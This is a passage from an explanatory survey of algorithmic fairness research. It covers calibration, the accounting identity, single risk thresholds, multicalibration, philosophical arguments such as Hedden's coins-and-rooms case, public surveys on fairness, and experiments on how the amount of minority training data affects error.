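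Whether such a gap is unfair is a separate question. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the weather on ten winter days a year ahead. The forecaster gives each day an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B, and it rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts could hardly have been better. Yet A's sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain and B's only 20%, and A's mayor might complain that this kept tourists away. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance. This reply depends on there being no information that could have separated them, which is easier to accept for weather a year ahead than for a bank that chose which questions to ask its applicants.

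### The accounting identity

The lower bounds don't determine how large each violation will be for a particular score. Elzayn and Goldin's *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives an exact total of the violations for any globally calibrated score. A score is globally calibrated if, among all people with a score of s, a share s have the outcome, even if that share differs between groups.

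The identity adds up two quantities for a pair of groups:

- Weighted miscalibration, M, compares the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score.
- Weighted imbalance, B, compares the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome.

Each comparison subtracts the second group's figure from the first group's. Its weight is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by both groups' shares of those people. A score that only one group receives therefore has no weight.

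The derivation uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. With these weights, M is the average covariance between outcome and group membership among people with the same score, and B is the average covariance between score and group membership among people with the same outcome. Any covariance splits into an average within classes and a part due to differences between the classes. Splitting by score, and using global calibration to replace the average outcome at each score with the score itself, gives

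covariance of outcome and group = M + covariance of score and group.

Now let q be the overall base rate, d the difference in average score between people with and without the outcome, and D the difference in the first group's prevalence between the same two classes. The covariance of outcome and group is q(1 − q)D. Splitting the covariance of score and group by outcome gives B + q(1 − q)dD. Substituting both,

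M + B = q(1 − q)(1 − d)D.

For a globally calibrated score, q(1 − q)(1 − d) is the mean squared error. It equals q(1 − q) if the score doesn't separate the two outcomes at all, and zero if it separates them perfectly. So

M + B = mean squared error × D.

In the population of 1,000, 300 people have the outcome and 700 do not. Each class includes 100 people from the smaller group, which therefore makes up 33.3% of those with the outcome and 14.3% of those without it, so D is 0.190. The table compares two crude scores.

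| | Everyone scored at their group's base rate | Everyone scored 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Weighted miscalibration | 0 | 0.040 |
| Weighted imbalance | 0.0381 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0381 | 0.040 |

If each person's score is their group's base rate, the scores are perfectly calibrated within groups, but members of the smaller group score 0.25 higher than members of the larger group with the same outcome. Giving everyone a score of 0.3 removes that imbalance, but the score is too low for the smaller group and too high for the larger one. If a better model cut the mean squared error to 0.10, the total of miscalibration and imbalance would fall to 0.019. This total reaches zero only if the score is perfect or the base rates are equal, which implies the impossibility theorem for risk scores.

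Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in yes-or-no prediction. In their tests on four public datasets, the total of the fairness violations closely followed the identity. Methods designed to reduce one kind of violation tended to increase another, and they usually raised the total because they also reduced accuracy.

The conclusion needs a large qualification because M and B can be positive or negative, so violations in opposite directions cancel. Hardt's example of a college that judges the majority perfectly and tosses a coin for the minority shows the problem. Suppose the minority is 10% of applicants, half of each group is qualified, and the college scores every minority applicant 0.5. Qualified minority applicants then score 0.5 lower than qualified majority applicants, while unqualified minority applicants score 0.5 higher than unqualified majority applicants.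 The two differences have equal weights and cancel exactly. Calibration within each group is also perfect, so the total is zero, even though Hardt rightly called the system blatantly unfair. Elzayn and Goldin warn that canceling out does not make such differences ethically acceptable. A regulator would have to look at each difference separately.

The error in the identity also differs from overall accuracy. For yes-or-no predictions, Elzayn and Goldin replace each prediction with the share of people given that prediction who have the outcome, and use the mean squared error of those shares. Suppose 25 of 100 borrowers will default. A bank that approves everyone predicts correctly for 75 borrowers and has a mean squared error of 0.188. Another bank flags 40 borrowers as likely defaulters, and 20 of those do default. It also predicts correctly for 75 borrowers, but its mean squared error is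 0.146. For the same D, the second bank's total is therefore 22% smaller.

### One threshold for everyone

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) work out which defendants a court should detain before trial. They count each violent crime prevented as a benefit of 1 and each detention as a harm of c. Detaining someone whose risk of committing a violent crime is r then has an average net benefit of r − c. The court therefore does best by detaining everyone whose risk is above c and nobody else, using the same threshold for every group. Setting c to 0.5 gives the rule that maximises accuracy.

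Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule satisfying either demographic parity or equal false positive rates generally needs a separate risk threshold for each group. Separate thresholds prevent less crime than a single threshold that detains the same number of people. If a court detained white defendants with a risk above 0.1 and black defendants with a risk above 0.2, it would detain a white defendant at 0.12 and release a black defendant at 0.18. Detaining the second defendant instead of the first would prevent more crime on average.

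"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates how much fairness constraints reduce public safety, using the records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County. The paper's own risk model, which did not use race, predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years. The paper compares each constrained rule with a single risk threshold for all defendants, with every rule detaining 30% of them.

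| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold detained 40% of black and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of those who were black and 14% of those who were white.

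The percentages depend on detaining 30% of defendants in every scenario. A court could instead raise the threshold for everyone, which would reduce wrongful detentions in both groups but allow some additional crime, or replace jail with supervision so that mistakes do less harm. The utility also treats every detention as equally harmful, although, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge, jailing the only carer of young children does more harm. It ignores long-term effects and uses arrests to measure crime. Faulty outcome records would invalidate this result and the guarantees about calibration.

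Within those limits, the theorem gives a serious argument for a single threshold, under which everyone with the same risk gets the same decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to thresholds that differ by race.

### Equal standards with unequal error rates

A single threshold can produce unequal false positive rates even when the risk estimates are correct and the base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this with two simulated populations that have the same average risk but different spreads. A simpler version has 100 people in each group, three levels of risk and a threshold of 0.5.

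| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk | 45 | 15 |
| People with a 30% risk | 25 | 75 |
| People with a 60% risk | 30 | 10 |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share detained | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 6% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 72% |

The court detains everyone with a 60% risk of offending and releases everyone else, whatever their group. Group A has three times as many people at that risk as group B, and in both groups two in five of them would not have offended. People in group A who would not have offended are therefore three times as likely to be detained as those in group B.

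Two groups can face the same standard and still have different error rates, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold affects people at the margin, whose risk is close to it, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. Error rates are therefore poor evidence of the standard a court applied.

To equalize the false positive rates here while still detaining 40 people, the court would have to release about seven members of group A with a 60% risk and detain about seven members of group B with a 30% risk. This would lead to about two more crimes. The court would also have to explain to the seven from group B why it detained them but released people with twice their risk.

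The argument is sound only if the risk estimates use the available information equally well for both groups. Group B's members might receive similar estimates because they really are alike, or because the system has little information about them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who exploits this ambiguity. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the official detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. For black defendants, the official uses prior arrests to separate risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, the official ignores prior arrests and assigns everyone a risk of 20%. The estimates are calibrated within both groups and the threshold is the same for all, yet the official detains no white defendants.

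Comparing accuracy across groups would not expose the scheme. If 40 of every 100 black defendants have a 10% risk, 40 have a 20% risk and 20 have a 40% risk, the decisions are correct for 76% of black defendants and 80% of white defendants. White defendants, the favoured group, seem to be better predicted because releasing all of them is correct for the 80% who do not reoffend. Mean squared error is higher for white defendants, at 0.160 compared with 0.148 for black defendants, but a white population that was truly harder to predict would produce the same figures. Detecting the scheme therefore requires inspecting what information the official left out.

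American lenders discriminated in a similar way when they judged applicants by neighbourhood and refused creditworthy people in poor areas. Unlike the official, who ignores information about the group he wants to release, the lenders ignored information about the group they wanted to refuse. In both cases the score is calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, but the decisions still discriminate because the predictions are less accurate than they could have been.

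### Multicalibration

One remedy is to require calibration within many more groups. If a lender's scores must be calibrated among applicants with steady jobs in poor neighbourhoods, not just in each neighbourhood as a whole, the lender can't score them all at the neighbourhood average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this requirement multicalibration. The developer chooses a large collection of groups, which may overlap, such as every group that can be described by four recorded attributes. The score must be approximately calibrated within each of them.

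Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Look for a group and a narrow range of scores in which the average score differs from the actual outcome rate by more than a set tolerance. Skip combinations that contain too few people.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such combination remains.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that might use a risk score to choose patients for follow-up visits. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.3 and 30 of them fall ill, so the score is calibrated overall. If 20 of the 40 older patients fall ill but only 10 of the 60 younger ones do, the algorithm raises the older patients' scores to 0.5 and lowers the younger patients' to 0.17. Mean squared error among the 100 falls from 0.21 to 0.183. The change may upset calibration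 for another group that overlaps with these two, such as the patients of one clinic, so the search has to continue. The search must end because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount.

This is an advantage over equal accuracy and equalized odds, both of which can lead to levelling down. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a developer can apply the procedure to any existing model and that the squared error only decreases. The resulting model is more complicated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee is looser, allowing the squared error to exceed that of the original model by up to six times the tolerance.

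Multicalibration doesn't equalize error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think it sometimes shouldn't. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A testing company would mislead its Ashkenazi customers if it lowered their risk estimates to match other groups' false positive rates. It should instead look for information that distinguishes one Ashkenazi customer from another. Loans are a harder case because past discrimination may have lowered a group's incomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that a lender may then have reason to deliberately depart from accurate scores.

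The method also depends on what the records contain. If the only recorded attribute is membership of a disadvantaged group, no algorithm can find the group's creditworthy members, and giving every member the group average satisfies the requirement. The extra procedure may also add little for many ordinary groups. In the income data, Liu and colleagues found that plain logistic regression was already close to calibrated for groups defined by age, education, working hours, and race and sex combined.

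Very small groups remain the main difficulty. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require every group to exceed a minimum share of the population, and their algorithm needs more cases as that minimum falls. Lowering it from 10% to 1% multiplies their bound on the number of cases by about 32. The algorithms also use data that could otherwise train the original model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) points out that existing methods need additional validation data for the corrections and repeatedly round the scores.

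Greater precision also requires many more cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks, the number of cases needed for multicalibration is roughly proportional to 1/error³, compared with 1/error² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many cases, rather than the four times needed for ordinary calibration.

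Okoroafor extends that result to collections with too many groups to list, but weights each group's error by its size. With a total error of 0.01, the scores for a group that makes up 5% of the population can still be off by 20 percentage points on average, and the scores for a group that makes up 1% can be anything. A hospital could therefore meet a standard that sounds strict even if its scores for patients with a rare condition were worthless.

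Checking a model for multicalibration from the outside may be harder than building a multicalibrated model. Okoroafor proves that estimating the multicalibration error of a given score can be NP-hard, even for collections of groups where an efficient algorithm can learn a multicalibrated score. A stricter version of multicalibration, which lets the auditor choose a different group at each score level, is easier to check. A regulator could therefore find the stricter version more practical to require, although developers may need more data to satisfy it.

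## Thought experiments and surveys on what fairness requires

The proofs show that we must choose between criteria but give no reason to prefer one. Some philosophers and legal scholars look for a reason by imagining cases where it seems clear what is fair and checking which criteria fit that judgment. Other researchers survey members of the public about what is fair.

### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden describes a game of chance. Each player gets a weighted coin at random, with a label showing its true chance of landing heads. The players then go at random into room A or room B. A predictor reads each label, uses the number as the player's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

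Room A gets 12 players with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B gets 10 players with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The table shows the results if the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
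| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score of players who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of players who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated within each room. For example, 9 of the 12 players with a score of 0.75 get heads. But calibration is only one of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists from the literature, and the predictor violates the other ten, including equal accuracy, equalized odds and demographic parity. The impossibility theorems can't explain these violations, because the rooms have equal base rates.

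Hedden's argument has four steps:

1. The predictor is perfectly fair. It ignores which room a player is in and uses only the relevant fact about each coin, and no other predictor could be expected to do better.
2. It violates every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.
3. If a criterion were necessary for fairness, no fair predictor could violate it.
4. Therefore none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness.

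Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the first step. One objection is that nothing depends on these predictions, so they can't be unfair to anyone. Hedden replies that anyone who says this concedes that the predictor is fair, and he argues that adding prizes would not make it unfair. He also thinks a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. He alludes to an evening in 1995 when the black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club, and a woman there mistook him for staff and asked him to fetch her coat.

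The argument applies to any well-calibrated predictor of reoffending, not just to predictions about coins. If we sort the defendants into two rooms at random, the predictor may violate the same criteria between the rooms. Past injustice may have shaped the defendants' records, but the predictor treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

Hedden's conclusion is about what fairness requires, while the three claims about accuracy are about what is enough for it. The loan example already showed that equal accuracy isn't enough, because the predictions for groups A and B were equally accurate but made opposite errors. The coin example suggests that equal accuracy isn't required either. It best fits the third claim, that the best attainable accuracy is enough, because players in both rooms get the best predictions anyone could make. But one fair case can't prove that this is always enough, and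 Hedden doubts that even calibration is sufficient.

He also accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, and that people sometimes have good reason to change or abandon a fair predictor because its use harms a disadvantaged group. Where possible, he would address the harm by other means. For instance, a city that charges people for driving at rush hour could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners.

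### Real groups and rooms

Hedden admits that rooms differ from races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply, written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, arguing that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about its chance of landing heads, whereas a loan applicant has no such label. The coin case therefore leaves out whether the bank could have made better predictions, which is the question that causes most trouble for the third claim.

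If 40 players with these coins were split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of getting exactly Hedden's rooms would be about 1 in 138 billion. The argument still holds, because it needs only a possible case, and random sorting would often produce smaller differences between the rooms. But when large social groups have very different spreads of risk, chance is an unlikely cause, and the real cause may involve injustice.

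In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), a reply to Hedden, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone agree that the predictor in his example does no wrong, because the gap in accuracy has an innocent statistical cause, nothing is at stake and no group is oppressed. But they think the gap starts to seem unfair if the game is repeated with benefits and burdens attached. If each correct prediction earned the player a dollar, players in room A would average 80 cents a round and those in room B 60 cents, for as long as the game went on. Hedden would call that bad luck. Lazar and Stone argue that an example without any injustice can't show which norms apply in an unjust society.

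Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, instead argues against calibration, the one criterion that Hedden does not reject. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If this is right, none of the eleven criteria is necessary for fairness.

### Unequal performance as an injustice

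Lazar and Stone propose that a model is just only if its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups can't be improved "without a disproportionate decline" in its performance for advantaged ones. Suppose a developer could raise a model's accuracy for a disadvantaged minority from 65% to 80% by lowering its accuracy for the majority from 90% to 89%. Keeping the original model would presumably be unjust. If gaining one point for the minority required losing 20 for the majority, keeping the original would probably be acceptable. People will disagree about cases in between.

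The injustice is worse when the cause of the gap is more objectionable. Lazar and Stone give the example of exam-monitoring software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. Infra-marginality is a less objectionable cause, so it makes the injustice less severe. Who uses the model also matters, since a state or a large technology company has more power than a small contractor.

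Lazar and Stone hold that a model can be criticised for performing poorly for a disadvantaged group, whatever its downstream effects. But performance depends on the threshold, which is part of the decision about how to use the model. They therefore suggest that developers test a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the final choice of threshold to those with the authority to make it.

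This position conflicts with the first claim, that high overall accuracy is enough. It doesn't support the second, because it permits gaps that nobody could reasonably close and doesn't count levelling down as an improvement. It is closest to the third but requires more for disadvantaged groups, since a developer may have to give up some accuracy for the majority to improve accuracy for these groups.

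### Error rates as a warning

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), separates what we should believe from what we should do. After a bat gets into a house, a doctor may think the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but still treat the baby, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial. The accuracy of a prediction affects how far to believe it, but the right action also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Hellman thinks equal predictive value is the wrong test for fairness because fairness is mostly about how people are treated.

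She illustrates this with an imaginary exam taken by 100 women and 100 men. An A is meant to show that a student is prepared, and a C that the student is not.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, given an A | 60 | 16 |
| Prepared, given a C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, given an A | 20 | 5 |
| Unprepared, given a C | 14 | 57 |
| Share of As that are correct | 75% | 76% |
| Share of Cs that are correct | 70% | 72% |
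| Accuracy | 74% | 73% |
| Share of prepared students given a C | 9% | 58% |
| Share of unprepared students given an A | 59% | 8% |

The grades are almost equally accurate for men and women, and an employer could trust them about equally for both. Yet most prepared men get a C, while most unprepared women get an A. This counts strongly against the claim that equal accuracy is enough for fairness.

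Hellman suggests comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which here is about 6.5 for women and 0.14 for men. This ratio can reflect how an institution weighs one kind of mistake against the other. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, whereas airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. A court that applied Blackstone's standard to white defendants and the airport's to black defendants would plainly discriminate.

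But unequal error ratios don't prove that an institution used different standards. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court would release nearly all of them, and its ratio of errors would change even though its standard had not. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to check whether the data are biased and whether the predictions carry an old injustice into a new setting. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that holds this against them may be predicting accurately, but it makes them suffer again because of a wrong that someone else did to them.

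Hellman supports none of the three claims. She doubts that anyone has a right to the most accurate test available, and says such a right would be unrelated to fairness between groups anyway. But she recommends better accuracy as a remedy, because it reduces both kinds of error and the gap between groups. She notes that unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones, so an algorithm with access to race could use housing data only where it improves accuracy. She argues that American law restricts this less than many developers assume, though it forbids separate thresholds by race. Another remedy is to make the errors less harmful, for example by offering people with high risk scores support instead of jailing them.

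The philosopher Robert Long goes further in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), arguing against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. Computer scientists often describe a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates. Long objects that this assumes both measure something morally important. Hellman's example of random arrests suggests one reason to doubt that equal false positive rates do. If a court wrongly detains 20 of 100 harmless defendants, its false positive rate is 20%. If the police then bring in another 100 harmless people and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 10%, although the same 20 people are still in jail.

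If Long is right, the third claim faces one fewer objection, because the best attainable predictions often have unequal false positive rates. This doesn't show that the claim is true. Other critics doubt that any such measure can settle whether a system is fair. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) argues that most prominent criteria equalize some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy can't ensure equal justice. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

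### Surveys and choice experiments

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, proposed choosing the criterion that best matches the public's idea of fairness. They recruited 100 online workers for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Each participant compared up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms. For each pair, they saw the race, gender and true outcome of ten people, along with both algorithms' predictions, and chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. The researchers then tested which of four criteria best explained each participant's choices: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or equal positive predictive values.

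The researchers had expected most people to favour equal error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the medical one. But demographic parity best matched participants' judgments in both, even when the researchers explained the other criteria and calculated the figures for them. The two algorithms in each pair always had the same overall accuracy, so the experiment can't show that people would give up accuracy to get demographic parity.

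*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) describes other early studies that reached different results. Harrison and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred bail algorithms with equal false positive rates. Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that people wanted predictions of child maltreatment to have equal true positive rates as well. For loans, people preferred decisions that took account of each applicant's rate of repayment.

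Recent studies find little agreement even within one setting. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped people's preferences among seven measures for a job-matching system into five clusters. Two clusters had no particular preference for fairness measures, and only one tended to prioritise disparate impact, which compares groups' selection rates. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants judged features such as credit history and gender, and could pick a different criterion for each. Their most common choice, made 31 times, was counterfactual fairness, under which a prediction would stay the same if the person belonged to another group. They chose rules of their own 28 times and equal true positive rates 20 times. Experts more often use demographic parity, which is easier to apply.

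In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, the largest recent comparison of accuracy with fairness, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each person considered one of four scenarios, and some had to choose between accuracy and avoiding bias. Their four options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but otherwise gave correct results to one that didn't favour brunettes but gave highly incorrect results.

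| Scenario | Put accuracy first | Accepted strong bias |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | 80% | 45% |
| Medical insurance | 78% | 45% |
| Mortgages | 75% | 43% |
| Hiring | 68% | 37% |

The second column includes the people in the third, and the rest of them accepted moderate bias.

### How wording and stakes change the answers

Bosri and colleagues chose the word "favours" because they thought a harsher word might lead people to give the answer that sounded respectable. The wording seems to have affected the answers. One participant wrote that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group". Others accepted the bias because the favoured group was small and everyone else would still get correct results. Their reasoning is close to the first claim about accuracy, but here the system gives the small group an advantage instead of failing it, and the question doesn't mention anyone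 who loses as a result. Bosri and colleagues recognise that in hiring, favouring one applicant can harm another as surely as open discrimination does.

The options also paired fairness with a large loss of accuracy. Someone who accepts strong favouritism to avoid highly incorrect prison sentences might refuse it if fairness reduced accuracy by only one percentage point. It also matters what else people would give up for fairness. When fairness was weighed against the risk that employees could find out whose data had trained the system, 76% of people in the hiring scenario put fairness first, while 60% in the mortgage scenario put privacy first.

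People may favour accuracy more when the stakes are high. Bosri and colleagues cite earlier work in which people prioritised accuracy in medical decisions, and in their own survey the share choosing accuracy was highest for prison sentences. But the four shares in the table did not differ significantly, so the survey is weak evidence that higher stakes changed people's answers.

People also judge a gap differently depending on what they know about its cause. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer detectors for two races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three joint systems, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% and 78%.

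Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairer. This is odd if all three systems were available, because 88% accuracy for both races is better for race B and no worse for race A. The ratings make more sense if participants thought 78% was the best anyone could do for race B, and in that case the ratings support the third claim.

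Tong and colleagues summarise the effect of unequal data inconsistently. In the abstract, they report that people especially favoured keeping gaps that were consistent with data imbalances, but in the introduction they say that people found gaps less acceptable when they blamed biased or imbalanced data collection. They also recruited an unusual sample, from university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and online data science groups.

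### Majority opinion and minorities

A survey can show which rules people understand and are likely to accept, and whether experts' habits differ from what the public wants. But a simple majority hides a minority's opinion, just as overall accuracy hides the errors a system makes on that minority. Suppose 80% of a majority and 20% of a minority think a system is fair, and the minority is a tenth of the population. Then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of people approve, even though 80% of the minority, the group with reason to complain, does not.

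In two experiments with 1,193 people, one on hiring and the other on bail, Lima and colleagues asked participants to judge an algorithm that treated all groups alike, one that prioritised historically privileged groups, or one that prioritised historically marginalised groups. People of every political leaning and identity liked the first and condemned the second, but they disagreed about the third. In the bail experiment, members of racial minorities rated it as highly as equal treatment, while members of the dominant racial group rated it as badly as the algorithm that prioritised privileged groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals and conservatives divided in the same way.

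The disagreement was partly about facts, because participants had different beliefs about which groups, if any, were marginalised. Telling them that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust didn't change their views of the third algorithm. Tong's participants also based their judgments on what they believed had caused a gap. Because opinion can't settle the cause, someone has to investigate whether a minority gets worse predictions because its cases are harder or because the developer collected too few of them.

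Even if everyone agreed on the facts, a vote could not show that a minority ought to bear a burden that benefits the majority. Researchers can at least report minority opinion separately, as they would with accuracy, but they need a large enough sample. An ordinary survey of 100 people would include only about ten members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

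## Experiments on the amount of minority data

Hardt expected models to make worse predictions for minorities because minorities supply fewer cases to learn from. To test this, researchers can train the same kind of model many times, changing only the number of cases from each group, and measure the errors on new people. Any consistent change in a group's error then comes from the change in the data. Comparing existing systems can't isolate this effect, because a minority may also differ from the majority in its base rate or in how predictable its outcomes are. The experiments can't show whether a gap in error between groups matters in use, because a hospital's patients may differ from those in the dataset, and the harm from a wrong prediction depends on what doctors do with it.

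### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's error into three parts. They imagine training a model repeatedly, each time on a new random sample of the same size.

- Noise is the error that even the ideal score would make.
- Bias is the gap between the ideal score and the model's average score over all the samples. In this sense, the word has nothing to do with prejudice.
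- Variance measures how much the score for the same person changes from one sample to the next.

For squared error, the parts add up:

mean squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Suppose the ideal score for some loan applicants is 0.2, but the model gives them 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between training samples. The noise is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the squared bias and the variance are 0.01 each, so the mean squared error is 0.18. A similar formula holds for the share of wrong predictions, except that variance can reduce the error, because an unusual sample may make the model right about someone it usually gets wrong.

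The remedy for a gap between groups depends on whether they differ in variance, bias or noise. More cases from the worse-served group should reduce its variance. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, such as one that can treat a unique name as suspicious in one group and ordinary in another. If the groups differ in noise, only better variables can close the gap without making predictions worse for someone.

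More minority data can sometimes reduce bias as well as variance, but it never affects the noise. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that minimising the average error pulls a model towards the majority's pattern, so a shortage of minority cases can increase both bias and variance.

### Learning curves

Chen and colleagues estimate the value of extra data by plotting each group's error against n, the number of training cases from that group. The points usually lie close to a curve of the form

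error = a × n^(−b) + d.

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the error falls toward d. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.5.

| Training cases from the group | Error if the floor is 5% | Error if the floor is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| 90,000 | 5.3% | 10.3% |

Suppose a majority has 90,000 cases and an error floor of 5%. If a minority has the same floor but only 1,000 cases, its error is 2.8 percentage points higher. Collecting 9,000 more minority cases cuts the gap to 0.7 points. If the minority's floor is instead 10%, the gap would still be 4.7 points even with unlimited minority cases.

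The floor combines the noise with any bias that remains in the chosen kind of model, so a high floor doesn't prove that a group is inherently hard to predict. The floor is also hard to estimate because real datasets are often too small for the curve to flatten.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried their method on three datasets, and the results only partly support Hardt's claim. The first task was to predict which of 32,561 people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Women made up 33% of the data, yet the model's error was about 8.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. Only about 10% of the women earned that much, compared with 30% of the men, so predicting a low income for every woman would have been about 90% accurate.

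Men had a higher false positive rate than women (11.1% versus 3.3%) but a lower false negative rate (38.8% versus 44.8%). Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated that with unlimited data, the gaps would be about 4 points for false negatives and 8 points for false positives. The false positive gap was already about 8 points, so more of the same data would probably not reduce it.

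Better variables might help more. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, so Chen and colleagues suggest dividing these jobs into finer categories. In preliminary tests they also tried a separate model for each group, the remedy Hardt had considered, but errors rose in both groups because each model was trained on fewer cases.

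The second task was to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would die there, using notes from their first 48 hours. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the data, even though white patients made up 71%. It was highest for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other", about 15% of the data. Death rates don't fully explain these differences, since Hispanic and black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates. *Early and fair COVID-19 outcome risk assessment using robust feature selection* reports another exception to Hardt's rule, in which models performed best for Asian patients and patients of unrecorded race, despite their small numbers.

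Among the cancer patients in intensive care, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The learning curves suggested that adding patients would not reduce these errors, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and more detailed medical histories instead.

The third task, predicting a book's star rating from the text of a review, fits Hardt's argument best. Of the 13,244 reviews, 18% were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men, though the estimated error floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011. Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

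This is good evidence that a shortage of data caused the original gap. But the floors are hard to believe, because they imply that a model trained on enough reviews would typically miss the rating by only about 0.03 stars.

### Changing each group's share

Adding minority cases changes both the size of the dataset and the minority's share of it. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) separated the two by keeping the total fixed and varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. They used datasets of photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes.

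Overall error changed little across the middle of the range, but the errors for individual groups often changed considerably. In the skin data, overall error rose sharply only when less than 20% of the images came from patients aged 55 or over.

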